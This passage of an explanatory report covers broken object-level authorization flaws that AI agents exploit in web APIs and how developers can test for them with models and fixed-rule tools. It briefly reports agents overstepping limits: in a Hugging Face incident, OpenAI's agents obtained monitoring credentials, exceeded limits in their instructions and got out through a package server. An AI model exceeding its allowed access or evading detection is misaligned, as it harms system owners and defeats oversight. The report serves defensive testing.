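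Insider-threat programs also depend on deterrence. Fear of being fired or prosecuted may keep an employee from reading a colleague's files, but an agent has no career to lose, so a threat of dismissal in its instructions is empty. An agent also has no debts or grievances for an investigator to look for beforehand. A developer can, however, train a model to respect limits.

The comparison also depends on whose system is at risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says agents combine the characteristics of insiders and outsiders. An agent on the tennis company's own network is an insider there, while Ana's agent is an outsider with a customer's token.

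### What the API owner and the operator can each do

ASD similarly divided its advice in its statement on the gym case. It told people who use agents to limit them to low-risk tasks and review their actions, and it told organizations with online services to expect agents to find and exploit flaws "at speed and scale".

| Only the API owner can | Only the operator can |
|---|---|
| Check on the server whose record a request would change | See the agent's instructions and, where available, its reasoning |
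| Enforce booking limits for every caller, whatever software it uses | Choose the agent's tools and keep unrelated credentials away from it |
| Limit how many requests its server accepts from an account | Hold an action for a person's approval before it leaves the harness |
| Make a cancellation reversible | Shut down the agent and every copy of it |

The API owner may not know when an agent is calling. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* describes attackers who labeled their scanning as traffic from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The caller supplies this label, and nothing in the request proves it. AI companies publish address lists that let a website verify their crawlers, but these lists wouldn't have identified the agents that worked through urlquery.net, because their requests came from that service's addresses. Even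 a verified name would show only who sent the request, and the API owner would still have to check whose booking the request was about.

The operator, by contrast, may know exactly what its agent was told to do, but it can't see whether the tennis server checks who owns a booking, and it can't add that check. It also has less incentive to prevent harm, because when its agent takes a shortcut through somebody else's service, the operator may get what it wanted while a stranger loses a booking. Ben therefore depends mainly on the tennis company for protection.

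An organization that runs agents against its own systems has both sets of defenses and may wrongly treat the failure of one as minor. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. On July 19, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm. Operators also still have security work to do when they buy an agent from a large developer. Security executives interviewed for *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) said businesses can no longer assume that a provider's built-in safeguards will meet their needs.

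### Whether this is ordinary security under a new name

Many security specialists see little new here. Adenike Cosgrove (2026), in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*, argues that agents amplify the risks of the access people give them. Broken object-level authorization supports this view. It is an old problem, and a server that lets Ben's account cancel Ana's booking is at fault whether Ben or his agent sends the request. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* quotes a specialist named Bernstein, who calls the rogue AI narrative "definitely overblown" and blames neglect of basic network hygiene.

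The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend handling agents within existing security frameworks, because AI systems are IT systems and established principles such as least privilege still apply. Treating agent security as a separate discipline could also lead companies to buy products marketed for it while their servers still fail to check who owns a booking.

But according to the same guidance, rules designed for people don't always carry over to agents. Bernstein also calls the speed of the Hugging Face attack a massive shift. Sabin (2026), in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, writes that agents can overwhelm the internet's defenses without inventing new methods, by quickly working through the ones people already use.

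The objection is mostly right for API owners, who need the same repairs as before but in a different order of priority. A gym that once put off adding a check on cancellations, because it assumed no thief would care about a waitlist, now has to consider that any member's agent might exploit the gap.

The objection is weaker for an operator. A company that asks only who might attack it will overlook its own scheduling assistant, and may give it a shared password and internet access because it seems harmless. *AI Security Priorities* discusses agents that somebody directs against their host systems, and notes that the vast majority of the defensive work would also help if nobody had directed them. The remaining work includes giving an agent an acceptable way to fail, which would not stop a deliberate attacker.

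It is less clear how much an ordinary business should spend on this. Alspach cautions that the cases disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic may not apply broadly to companies that don't test advanced models for hacking ability. A small company therefore has good reason not to plan around a swarm of 700 agents, but an ownership check in a booking system is still worth including because it costs little and also stops human intruders.

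## How developers test their own APIs with models

On August 11, 2026, the day after ABC News reported the gym case, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) advised organizations that build websites and online services to scan their own software for vulnerabilities, including with AI. ASD said how much they do should depend on their size and the risks they face. In April, it had told developers to consider using the most capable AI models to strengthen code before release.

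The August notice also recommends appropriate authentication for users. Authentication wouldn't have saved the stranger's place on the gym's waitlist, because the flaw there was BOLA. To find that kind of flaw before an agent does, a developer has to test authorization, which takes nine steps:

1. List every endpoint, including undocumented ones.
2. Write down who may do what.
3. Create test accounts and records.
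4. Have a model propose requests and the order in which to send them.
5. Send the requests.
6. Apply a test oracle, the rule that decides whether a response shows a flaw.
7. Confirm each apparent flaw.
8. Fix it.
9. Keep the test and run it on every later build of the software.

### Endpoints and permissions

The OpenAPI schema is the natural place to start a list of an API's endpoints, but it omits undocumented ones. Some of these appear in traffic, and Cosgrove and colleagues explain that Cloudflare catalogs its customers' endpoints this way. Endpoints that nobody has used lately won't appear in traffic, so a developer should also search the source code.

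*Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find an API's endpoints in its code. The model first picks out the files that may handle requests, then reads them and names the functions that serve those requests. The paper's program, FLINT, discards any name that doesn't exist in the code. This removes endpoints the model has invented, though the model can still miss real ones. Working through the code in order matters because an agent that just looks for flaws searches without direction and misses some, according to *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026).

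Suppose the tennis company's schema lists 18 endpoints, and the code contains two more, one of them a cancellation endpoint for an old version of the app. The company now has 20 to test. For each one, it writes down who may use it and on whose records. Four rows of the result might look like this:

| Action | Customer who made the booking | Another customer | Staff | No login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
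| View a booking | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Cancel a booking | Allow | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Read the staff note on a booking | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Close a court | Refuse | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define a flaw as a mismatch between such a policy and the server's behavior. If P is the intended policy and P′ is the decision that the server actually makes, the vulnerable requests q are

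{ q : P(q) = deny and P′(q) = allow }

The opposite mismatch occurs when the server refuses a request it should allow. Customers usually complain about these refusals, but nobody complains about a missing check until someone exploits it.

Sending requests can show a developer the policy an API enforces (P′), but not the policy it was meant to enforce (P). Liu and colleagues note that organizations rarely document the intended policy, so the source code is often the only real specification. A model can draft the table from that code, but if the code has no check on cancelling, the draft may record that anyone can cancel any booking. Someone who knows how the business is supposed to work therefore needs to approve the draft.

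### Accounts and the number of tests

The company then creates three test accounts, each with its own record: two customers, again named Ana and Ben, and a staff member named Carla. With two customers, the company can test whether one can access the other's bookings. It can use Carla's account to test the staff functions.

With n operations and m test identities, each operation has m records to act on, and m − 1 other accounts can try it on each record. That makes n·m·(m−1) cross-account tests. Trying each operation on each record without any login adds n·m. For the tennis company, with n = 20 and m = 3:

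- Cross-account tests: 20 × 3 × 2 = 120
- Tests without a login: 20 × 3 = 60
- Total: 180

The total simplifies to n·m², so doubling the number of accounts quadruples the number of tests. Six accounts would require 720 tests. A few well-chosen accounts, with at least two customers and one account for each other role, are therefore more useful than many identical customer accounts.

The API should allow some of the requests in the 180 tests. Carla acts on a customer's record in 40 of the tests, and the table allows staff to do many of those things. The count also assumes that every operation acts on somebody's record. Closing a court doesn't, so that endpoint needs only one attempt from each account and one without a login.

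The company should add 60 control tests in which each account uses each operation on its own record. Without them, the company could mistake a broken test for evidence that the server is secure. If Ben's token has expired, for example, the server will refuse all his requests, including any it would wrongly accept with a valid token.

Some flaws involve only one account, so cross-account tests can't reveal them. The gym's limit on early booking, for example, failed for Bird's own reservation. The tennis company needs a separate test in which Ana tries to book a court three weeks ahead. The server should refuse because the limit is two weeks.

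### Requests in the right order

Ben can't try to cancel Ana's booking until Ana has one, so the test needs at least three requests: Ana creates a booking, Ben tries to cancel it, and Ana checks whether it is still there. The last two requests must include the booking number that the server assigns in response to the first.

RESTler, which Atlidakis, Godefroid and Polishchuk introduced in 2019, was the first fuzzer to automatically build sequences of web API requests that depend on each other. It reads the API's schema to find which requests produce an identifier and which need one. It starts with single requests and adds one request at a time to the sequences that succeed, avoiding combinations that the service has already refused. RESTler found 28 bugs in GitLab, a code-hosting service, but it counted a bug only when the server reported an internal error (code 500). Atlidakis and colleagues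 acknowledged that this rule can't detect exposed information.

In *Checking Security Properties of Cloud Service REST APIs*, the same three researchers added rules that come closer to testing authorization. For example, a resource created with one user's token must not be accessible with another user's token, and nobody should be able to use a resource after it is deleted. With these rules, they found new bugs in Microsoft's cloud services without using a language model.

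When RESTler can't match an identifier to the request that needs it, a person has to add the connection by hand. A language model can do much of this work. In *RESTifAI*, Kogler, Ehrhart and colleagues (2025) have a model plan a sequence of requests that should succeed and fill in realistic values. If the server rejects a request, the model uses the error message to try again. Once the sequence works, the model replaces valid values with ones the service should refuse.

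Some of those replacements depend on common sense about the business. RESTifAI found that a hotel company's inventory service accepted a date range that ended before it began and returned a success code. A model could propose a test of the tennis company's two-week limit in the same way, if somebody has written the limit down. Most of the failed tests on the inventory service were invalid, partly because its schema left out some business rules.

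### Deciding whether a response shows a flaw

The simplest test oracle checks only the status code. If Ben tries to cancel Ana's booking, the test fails if he gets a success code and passes if he gets an error, but either result can be wrong.

| Reply to Ben | Ana's booking afterward | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 403 | Still there | The server refused correctly |
| 200 | Gone | Ben cancelled Ana's booking |
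| 200 | Still there | The server refused but sent a misleading code |
| 403 | Gone | Ben cancelled the booking despite the apparent refusal |

The third row would cause a false alarm. Some services answer a refused request with a success code and an error message in the body, and others report success for any deletion request, even if they deleted nothing.

The fourth row is worse because a test that checks only the status code would pass. This result can happen if the program cancels the booking before checking permission. Yang and colleagues found known vulnerabilities in which a check existed but did not protect the data, for instance because it ran after the access or on another branch of the code. A test of any request that changes a record therefore has to examine the record afterward.

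Liu and colleagues built their oracles around a unique marker, a random string nobody could guess. To test whether an attacker could read a victim's record, they put the marker in the record and searched the API's response to the attacker for an exact copy. If the API's response to Ben contains the random string from Ana's private note, he has read her note. Comparing two responses for similarity is less reliable, because any threshold for "similar" will misjudge some of them.

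The marker proves a leak when it appears, but its absence doesn't rule one out, because a response could include Ana's name and phone number without the note. A tester can reduce this risk by putting a different marker in every field that Ben shouldn't see.

To test whether an attacker can change a victim's data, Liu and colleagues have the attacker try to write a marker into the victim's record or delete the record. They then check the database for the marker or the deletion, and read the record again through the application as the victim. The database shows what the server stored, and the application shows whether the victim would notice. A developer can do both checks, but a scanner that works from outside usually has to rely on the application.

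A test can still give the wrong result if it checks too early. Some services accept a cancellation immediately but carry it out a minute later, so a check straight after the request would show the booking intact. The tester has to wait until the service has finished processing before checking.

### Confirming the flaw, fixing it and keeping the test

A failed test may mean the permission table is wrong rather than the server. For example, Ana and Ben might share a family membership that lets either of them cancel. The tester should repeat the test from a clean state, then ask whoever approved the table whether the server should have refused. Yang and colleagues counted a newly found vulnerability only after exploiting it on a local copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest privileges the endpoint accepted.

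After fixing cancellations, the tennis company should also check that Ben's request now fails, that Ana can still cancel her own booking, and that Carla can still cancel it for her. The checks for Ana and Carla are needed because Liu and colleagues found that a substantial share of patches blocked the attack by breaking legitimate functions, and some refused everybody.

It should also look at neighboring endpoints. If a developer forgot the ownership check on cancelling a booking, the endpoint for moving a booking to another hour may lack the check too.

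The company can then save the requests and expected results as an ordinary automated test. RESTifAI writes each sequence to a file that a standard testing program can replay, and a script can restore the database before every run. Liu and colleagues also have each destructive test create the records it will change and undo its changes at the end, so that one test doesn't delete a booking that the next one needs.

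Replaying a saved test doesn't require a model, so the result doesn't depend on a model's output. If somebody removes the ownership check while rewriting the cancellation code, the test fails before customers get the new version. A new endpoint has no test until somebody adds it to the list, so the company has to repeat the first steps whenever the API changes.

### The McHire flaw and AuthProbe

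The McHire leak shows what occasional testing can miss. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found it. After getting into a test account, they applied for one of its test jobs to see how an application looked to an employer, and a request made by the page led them to the unprotected endpoint. The endpoint exposed applicants' records along with tokens for logging in as those applicants.

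Paradox, the company that runs McHire, reported in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that the researchers retrieved seven chat records, five of which contained personal information, and that most records in the system contained none. Nobody else had logged in to the account since 2019. Paradox's penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system, had not found the flaw.

Barach released AuthProbe in July 2026 to look for flaws of this kind on every build. It contains no language model, so it gives a good idea of how far fixed rules can go. The operator supplies an OpenAPI schema and the credentials of at least two test users. AuthProbe then works in four stages:

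1. It searches the schema for pairs of endpoints in which one lists records and the other returns a single record by its identifier.
2. It requests each list as each user. AuthProbe assumes that a user may read whatever appears on their own list.
3. It fetches each of those records as the user who is entitled to it.
4. It requests the same records as every user whose list did not contain them.

If user a requests another user's record o and receives response r, AuthProbe reports a leak when

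Leak(a, o) = ok(r) ∧ obj(r) ∧ (id(r) = id(o))

The response must have a success code, its body must be a data object, and the identifier in that object must match the requested one. This rules out the generic error message that some services send with a success code.

Barach says the method compares the response with the owner's copy, but the published condition compares only the identifiers. If a server refused Ben's request but returned a success code, an error message and "id: 5107", the test would raise a false alarm. Putting a unique marker in Ana's booking and checking the response for it would avoid this.

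AuthProbe also makes three simpler checks. It tries identifiers close to one that a user owns, repeats requests without a login, and checks whether the difference between 403 and 404 responses reveals which records exist. It rates the severity of each finding, and by default a high or critical finding stops the build.

#### Results

Barach tested AuthProbe on two small recruitment services written for the purpose, one with the McHire flaw and one without it. Two test users, Alice and Bob, each had three job applications.

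On the vulnerable service, AuthProbe reported seven high-severity findings and one of medium severity. In six of the high-severity findings, Alice or Bob read one of the other's three applications. The seventh came from trying nearby ID numbers. The medium-severity finding was that the identifiers were predictable. AuthProbe reported nothing on the repaired service. A scan took 16 milliseconds with one application per user and 114 milliseconds with 50. Both programs ran on a single machine, and a real network would add delays.

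These results show that AuthProbe's main check works on the flaw it was built for, but they provide little evidence about two of its other checks. The vulnerable service required a login, so there was no missing login check to find. It also did not refuse requests for other people's records, so there was no telltale difference between refusals to detect.

Barach also made three changes to the repaired service at once, adding the ownership check, replacing the numbers with random identifiers and making all refusals look the same. If the tennis company added perfect ownership checks but kept its booking numbers, AuthProbe would still report a medium-severity finding, because it flags all purely numeric identifiers.

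#### Restrictions

AuthProbe's most important limitation is that it only reads records, so it would not have found the gym's flaw, which affected cancellations. Barach plans to add updates and deletions, and expects the same leak condition to work for both. That seems unlikely for deletions, because a successful deletion often returns no body, so there is no identifier to compare. AuthProbe would need to check afterward whether the record still exists.

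AuthProbe's automatic search looks only for pairs of GET endpoints, so it would have missed the faulty endpoint in the McHire case, which inspired the tool. That endpoint returned data in reply to a PUT request, which normally changes a record.

Relying on lists also fails when a badly broken server shows every customer a list of everybody's bookings. AuthProbe then treats every customer as authorized to read every booking, so it has nothing left to test. Barach acknowledges that an inaccurate list could distort the results. A written permission table would avoid this mistake, because the expected answer wouldn't come from the server under test.

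### Cloudflare's stateful scanner

Cloudflare's scanner looks for BOLA by sending real requests to a customer's API, including requests that try to change and delete records. It entered open beta on March 9, 2026, for customers of the company's API security product, according to Cloudflare's *New Vulnerability Scanner for API Shield* (2026). A "stateful" scanner carries information from one request to the next, as RESTler does.

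The customer uploads an OpenAPI schema and two sets of credentials, one for an "owner" and one for an "attacker", both legitimate users. The owner creates a resource, and the scanner then uses the attacker's credentials to try to read, change or delete it.

Cosgrove and colleagues explain that the scanner plans these requests by building a call graph, a map in which each endpoint is a point and each connection represents a piece of data that one request needs from another. Creating an order needs little or nothing from earlier requests, so it comes first. Changing the order's delivery address needs the order number, and adding a note may need both an order number and a note number.

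The language model works out these connections from the schema and invents realistic data where the schema leaves gaps. It must output the graph in a fixed format that ordinary software can read. The scanner then follows the graph and inserts the owner's or attacker's credentials at each step, so the model doesn't choose requests during the scan.

To run these tests, Cloudflare has to hold working credentials for its customers' services. It encrypts them on arrival, and only the program that runs a test can request their decryption.

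Cloudflare's *Configure Vulnerability Scanner via the API* includes a sample report that shows how the scanner evaluates responses. The owner creates an order and receives a 201, confirming its creation. The attacker tries to retrieve orders and receives a 403, then tries to delete the owner's order and receives a 204, a success code. The scanner issues a warning because the expected code for the deletion attempt was between 400 and 499.

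The warning is reasonable, but the range is a crude pass criterion. It includes 429 (too many requests) and 400 (malformed request), so a server that returned either code to the attacker would pass even if it had never checked permission. The sample also doesn't include a later request from the owner to check whether the order is gone.

The retrieval step could cause the opposite error. It tests whether the server refuses a request for the whole list of orders, and the scanner counts a 200 response as a failure. But in many services, any customer may request that list and will see only their own orders, so a correct server would return 200. Developers should therefore confirm the scanner's warnings against the stored records.

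Cloudflare also looks for BOLA in its customers' live traffic, but a new service has no traffic to examine. The scanner can test such a service before it has any users. According to the documentation, only enterprise customers can currently use the scanner.

### What the model adds, and what it shouldn't decide

Fixed rules work well on APIs that follow common conventions. For example, AuthProbe can pair a list of bookings with a single booking because their paths look alike. When the paths or field names are irregular, a person has to configure the tool or a model has to infer what the names mean. The University of Arizona's *LLM-Generated Authorization Tests for Microservices* also argues for having a model read the API's documentation. *LLM-Driven, Self-Improving Framework for Security Test Automation* (2025) also uses models to write BOLA tests, with relevant background from a database.

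Models are less dependable when they have to judge whether a check works. Yang and colleagues give the example of a business-intelligence platform where users can revoke their access tokens. Before deleting a token, the server runs a permission check and stops if it fails. But the server gives the check the caller's identity as the token's owner, without looking up who really owns it. In the tennis example, this would be like checking whether Ben may cancel one of his own bookings, then cancelling number 5107 without looking up whose it is.

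Yang and colleagues showed this code to the language model that FLINT uses and asked it to find authorization flaws, but it reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, the model cited the useless check. A request from a second account confirmed the flaw. The attacker received a success code, and the victim's token stopped working at once.

FLINT therefore lets the model report a suspected flaw but not rule one out. The model lists the places where an endpoint accesses stored data and may point to a check that protects them. A separate program with fixed rules then traces where the values in that check came from. If they all come from the caller, the check doesn't count as protection. Looking into a false report takes a developer some time, but wrongly ruling out a flaw can leave it in the service for years.

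A company that tests a running API can divide the work in the same way. The model may add any number of tests, but it may not delete one, change the permission table or excuse a failure. Markers and stored records determine the result. The model can tell the developer who reviews a failure why it may be a false alarm.

Fixed checks make mistakes too, as Cloudflare's range of status codes shows, but they make the same mistake every time, so a developer can find the cause and correct it. Yang and colleagues cite research in which models changed their answers from one run to the next, or when someone merely renamed parts of the code. Such inconsistent answers would be a poor basis for deciding whether to release a new version.

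### Testing without causing harm

A test that tries to delete another customer's booking may succeed, and on a live service that booking could belong to a real person. ASD recommends that businesses use AI to find and confirm flaws in a "secure, controlled and human-supervised manner". For an API, developers have to put most of those controls in place before the model sends its first request.

The tester needs written permission from whoever owns the system, even inside a single company. The permission should name the servers, accounts and kinds of request the test may use, and a person who can stop the test. The tennis company can't give permission on behalf of its payment processor or email provider, so if a cancellation triggers a refund and a message, the test should send both to stand-ins for those services.

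A company should run destructive tests on a staging copy, a separate installation of the service that customers don't use. Cloudflare, however, names the sample target in its setup instructions "Production API". Its scanner attacks records that the scanner's own test user created, which limits the danger, but a faulty endpoint may affect more than the record in the request. Barach suggests running AuthProbe against a temporary copy on every build and periodically against a fuller staging environment, where problems in gateways and other surrounding systems can also appear.

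The staging copy should contain invented customers. Developers sometimes fill it with a copy of the real database, and a successful test would then expose real people's records to the tester and possibly to the company that runs the model. The reports can also leak data. AuthProbe records only the identifiers and status codes needed to reproduce a finding, and leaves out the contents of the victim's record.

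Deletions need a limit that doesn't depend on the model. The program that sends the requests can keep a list of every record created during the test and block the deletion of any other record. It can also cap the number of requests. If a test still does damage, the company can restore the database from a saved copy.

A testing agent must also be unable to reach other systems. ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) warns about excessive access, untrusted inputs and automated actions without adequate safeguards. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, the agency urged care in deploying AI agents, according to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026). OpenAI's agents had understood the limits in their instructions but exceeded them, so a developer shouldn't rely on instructions to keep a testing agent inside the staging copy.

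AuthProbe does not scan a remote server unless the operator explicitly allows it. Barach presents this as protection against accidents and admits that a determined operator can bypass it. An agent with command-line access could also bypass it by changing the setting.

The safest arrangement is often to give the model no means of sending requests. In RESTifAI and Cloudflare's scanner, the model supplies a plan or a set of values, and ordinary software sends the requests. That software can reject every address outside the staging copy, whatever the model proposes. This arrangement loses some flexibility, because an agent that reads each response before choosing the next request may follow a lead that a plan written in advance would miss.

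If a company wants that flexibility, it should run the agent on a network with no route to the internet or to its live systems. Liu and colleagues tested their coding agents without network access and checked the logs after each run, mainly to keep the agents from looking up the official fixes. The company should also install the necessary software packages beforehand, because OpenAI's agents got out through the server that fetched packages for them.

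Developers can also use ready-made harnesses. ASD lists OpenHack, an open-source project from the security company Hadrian that runs inside widely available coding tools. That makes it easy to start a security test on a work laptop, which often holds passwords and keys for the live service. The test machine should have only the credentials of Ana, Ben and Carla, and those credentials shouldn't work on the live service.

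## What model-based API testing finds and what it misses

A developer deciding how far to trust these tests needs two measures. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the test reports:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of real flaws reported, FP the number of false alarms, and FN the number of real flaws missed. Precision can be measured by checking the reports, but recall requires a complete list of flaws, which hardly anyone has for a real service. Most evidence about missed flaws therefore comes from deliberately insecure applications or from flaws that one tester found and another didn't.

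### What fixed rules find

Sahin and colleagues measured what fixed rules can find without a language model. They added nine security checks to EvoMaster, an open-source fuzzer. EvoMaster first generates ordinary requests, then recombines the ones that worked into security tests, using the logins of at least two users. It needs no permission table because it infers the access rules from the server's refusals. If the server blocks Ben from editing Ana's booking but lets him delete it, EvoMaster reports a missing authorization check.

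EvoMaster found the planted flaw in each of nine tiny services in every run. The harder targets were eight deliberately insecure services and 36 from a research collection, including a Norwegian system for processing child benefit. One service belongs to both of these groups, so there were 52 services in all, including the nine tiny ones. EvoMaster spent an hour on each of the harder targets and repeated this ten times.

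| Kind of fault in the 36 services | Average number per run |
|---|---|
| Error message that reveals the program's inner workings | 115 |
| Operation that works but is missing from the schema | 96 |
| Script text accepted and returned unchanged | 41 |
| Change accepted without a login | 21 |
| Valid login wrongly treated as missing | 19 |
| Request refused with a login but accepted without one | 11 |
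| Replies that reveal which records exist | 2 |
| Missing authorization check | 0 |
| SQL injection | 0 |

EvoMaster also found no missing authorization checks or SQL injections in the eight insecure services. Sahin and colleagues didn't review those services by hand, so some of them may not have had these flaws. But EvoMaster missed at least one, a missing authorization check that an earlier study had found after leaving out the endpoints that change users' login details. The new runs included those endpoints, and EvoMaster may have locked itself out by changing its own test users' passwords.

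The rule for missing checks also works only if the server refuses some unauthorized changes. If a tennis booking server lets Ben edit, replace and delete Ana's booking, EvoMaster has no inconsistency to report. The rule doesn't cover reading data at all, which was the problem at McHire.

Sahin and colleagues say that existing fuzzers can't detect many of the faults they found. They base this on a review of published work rather than on running other tools on the same services. But about 190 of the roughly 306 faults per run didn't depend on a crash, so a fuzzer that watches only for crashes would have missed them.

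Some of the reports were false alarms. Sahin and colleagues investigated two services that EvoMaster had flagged for hidden endpoints and found none in either. The servers had listed operations that didn't exist and then answered requests for them with the wrong error codes. These two services account for 33 of the 96 faults of that kind. In the Norwegian system, the server returned a success code for a request made without a login, so EvoMaster reported that the request had worked. But the reply contained a message in Norwegian that the request had failed, which a language model could have read. Sahin and colleagues count such misuse of status codes as a serious fault in its own right, though it isn't the break-in risk that the report suggested.

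### An airline's bookings

*The Red Agent POV*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes an agent that found a BOLA flaw in an airline's booking API within 15 minutes. Wiz says its agent started with only the airline's website address. The agent read the code the site sends to every visitor's browser and used it to start an anonymous session. The API then returned a list of 942 operations, including some that took a plain booking number.

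The agent guessed that these operations might lack an ownership check, and the first number it tried returned a customer's full record. It then tried 20 consecutive numbers and got a different customer's record each time. The exposed records covered two years and included names, birth dates, billing addresses and partly hidden card numbers. Wiz says the anonymous session could also change or delete bookings, but doesn't describe any attempt to do so.

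If Wiz's report is accurate, an agent can find this flaw in a live service without a user account or a schema. The report gives little evidence of how often an agent would succeed, because Wiz sells the product, picked the case, and gives no miss rate, false-alarm rate or cost. Wiz also doesn't name the airline, so outsiders can't check the story.

Wiz's claim that conventional scanners can't detect this class of flaw is fair for scanners that look for malformed requests, but RESTler and AuthProbe both look for BOLA with fixed rules. The agent's advantage was that nobody had to give it a schema or test accounts first.

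An older case is easier to check because the target is public. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran a model-based tool in 2023 on Easy!Appointments, an open-source scheduling application. The tool found 15 BOLA flaws, which the developers have since patched.

### Agents and professional testers

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten professionals and several AI agents look for vulnerabilities in a live university network of about 8,000 machines, a much broader target than an API. Their own harness, ARTEMIS, runs several agents in parallel under a supervising model and checks each finding before submitting it.

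| Tester | Reports | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | $60, from average US pay |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | Not given |

The version of ARTEMIS that used several models beat nine of the ten professionals and cost almost the same per hour as a professional. The $18-an-hour version beat five of them, but nearly half its reports were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid reports.

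The hourly rates don't include the cost of supervising the agents. A researcher watched them at all times, ready to stop them, and one of the university's IT staff monitored the network. Lin and colleagues also paid each professional $2,000 for about ten hours, or about $200 an hour, far more than the $60 rate.

In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that default passwords had worked because the server returned a success code, when the server had sent it back to the login page. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web interface, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same interface and moved on. But it broke into an old server that every professional had missed, because their browsers would not load the server's page and ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

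Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. It could exploit these flaws but hadn't identified where to look.

The professionals had much less time than the week or two such a test normally takes, and the IT staff allowed actions they would usually have blocked. The sample was also too small for meaningful statistical tests.

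In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 testers into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and gave one member of each pair access to a model. Each tester had eight hours on an identical copy of a test network. The testers with a model made more valid findings and reached more machines, although a tester without one got the highest individual score. Those with a model also tested far more out-of-bounds targets, so having a person in charge didn't keep the testing within its limits.

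When Yu and colleagues ran the same model without a person, it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. ARTEMIS may have done better, placing second, because its harness and model were different. Yu and colleagues used a general coding tool with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model they chose partly because it rarely interrupts authorized security work. The harness alone can make a large difference, since GPT-5 beat five professionals when run in ARTEMIS but only two when run in Codex. Neither study used the strongest models of late 2026, so both may understate what agents can now do alone.

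### False alarms and repeated runs

In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the security testing company Ethiack, tested nine combinations of harness and model on three insecure web applications. Experts had listed 108 flaws in the applications, so the team could measure recall. They ran each combination three times on each application, and none found every flaw in a single run. The best overall, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a precision of 81%, so about one in five of its reports was wrong.

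Repeating a test can improve the results a lot or make them worse. The testing agent Strix, also with Sonnet 4.6, found nearly twice as many of the known flaws in three runs as in one, with few extra false alarms. PentAGI, another agent using the same model, produced so many false alarms over three runs that its combined score for precision and recall fell on one measure.

Demonstrating each flaw doesn't remove all the false alarms. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes agents that reported more than 200 flaws in about 25 web applications and demonstrated each one on a local copy. The paper doesn't name the applications because their vendors are still fixing them. Other agents filtered the reports, but people still had to review half of them, and many were false. The agents had sometimes overlooked settings that made the local copy behave differently from the live application.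 A flaw that appears on the tennis company's staging copy may also come from a check that somebody switched off for testing.

### Turning requirements into tests

Finding a broken business rule is harder because it requires knowing the rule first. *RESTestBench* (Kogler, Dornauer and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten models turn written requirements into API tests. It covers three services and 106 requirements, each written in a precise version that gives the steps, values and expected result, and a vague version that gives only the aim.

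The benchmark also includes 228 planted faults, each breaking a particular requirement. One makes the API return the right email addresses but attach them to the wrong users, so a test that only checks whether the addresses appear will pass. A model's score is the share of these faults that its tests catch.

Scores ranged from 13% for Llama 3.1 8B to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when models had precise requirements and a single attempt. The strongest models caught only 49–54% when the requirements were vague.

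Models generally did better when they could run a test, read the service's replies and revise the test. On vague requirements, GPT-5 Nano's score rose from 51% to 80% when it practiced on a correct service. But a developer looking for flaws can't count on having a correct service. When GPT-5 Nano practiced on a faulty one, the published averages imply a score of about 60%.

When the requirements were precise, four models caught more faults without seeing the service than after practicing on a faulty version. Kogler and colleagues suggest that a model adjusts its test to match the faulty behavior and so accepts the fault as correct. In the tennis example, if the server accepts a booking three weeks ahead, the model may treat that as allowed. The company can avoid this by setting the expected results before the model receives any replies.

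More expensive models didn't always produce better tests. With vague requirements, GPT-5 Nano caught 70% of the faults, averaged over correct and faulty services, at $0.41 per run of the benchmark, while Sonnet 4.5 caught 65% at $10.13. The requirements cover general behavior, including logins and access rights, so these scores don't measure how well the models detect security flaws specifically.

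### Why tests miss flaws

An agent can infer some business rules from clues in the software. Another installment of Wiz's *The Red Agent POV* describes an agent that got past a paywall in a company's data API by changing one value that the server should not have trusted. A paywall makes it fairly obvious that customers are supposed to pay. The tennis company's two-week limit is harder to infer if only a manager knows about it.

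Flaws that appear only after a long sequence of requests are also easy to miss. Unit 42 explains that each call can change the result of later ones, and that this logic usually sits in the web interface rather than in the schema the tool reads. If a flaw in refunds appears only after a customer has paid, moved a booking and then cancelled it, a test has to complete all three steps first. EvoMaster got a successful reply from only 55% of endpoints on average in the 36 research services, and most of its checks can't run without a successful request.

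EvoMaster can discover an undeclared operation on a path in the schema, but it can't discover a path that the schema omits. Wiz's agent found endpoints by reading the airline's browser code. The same method wouldn't reveal the tennis company's old cancellation endpoint if the current website no longer mentions it.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

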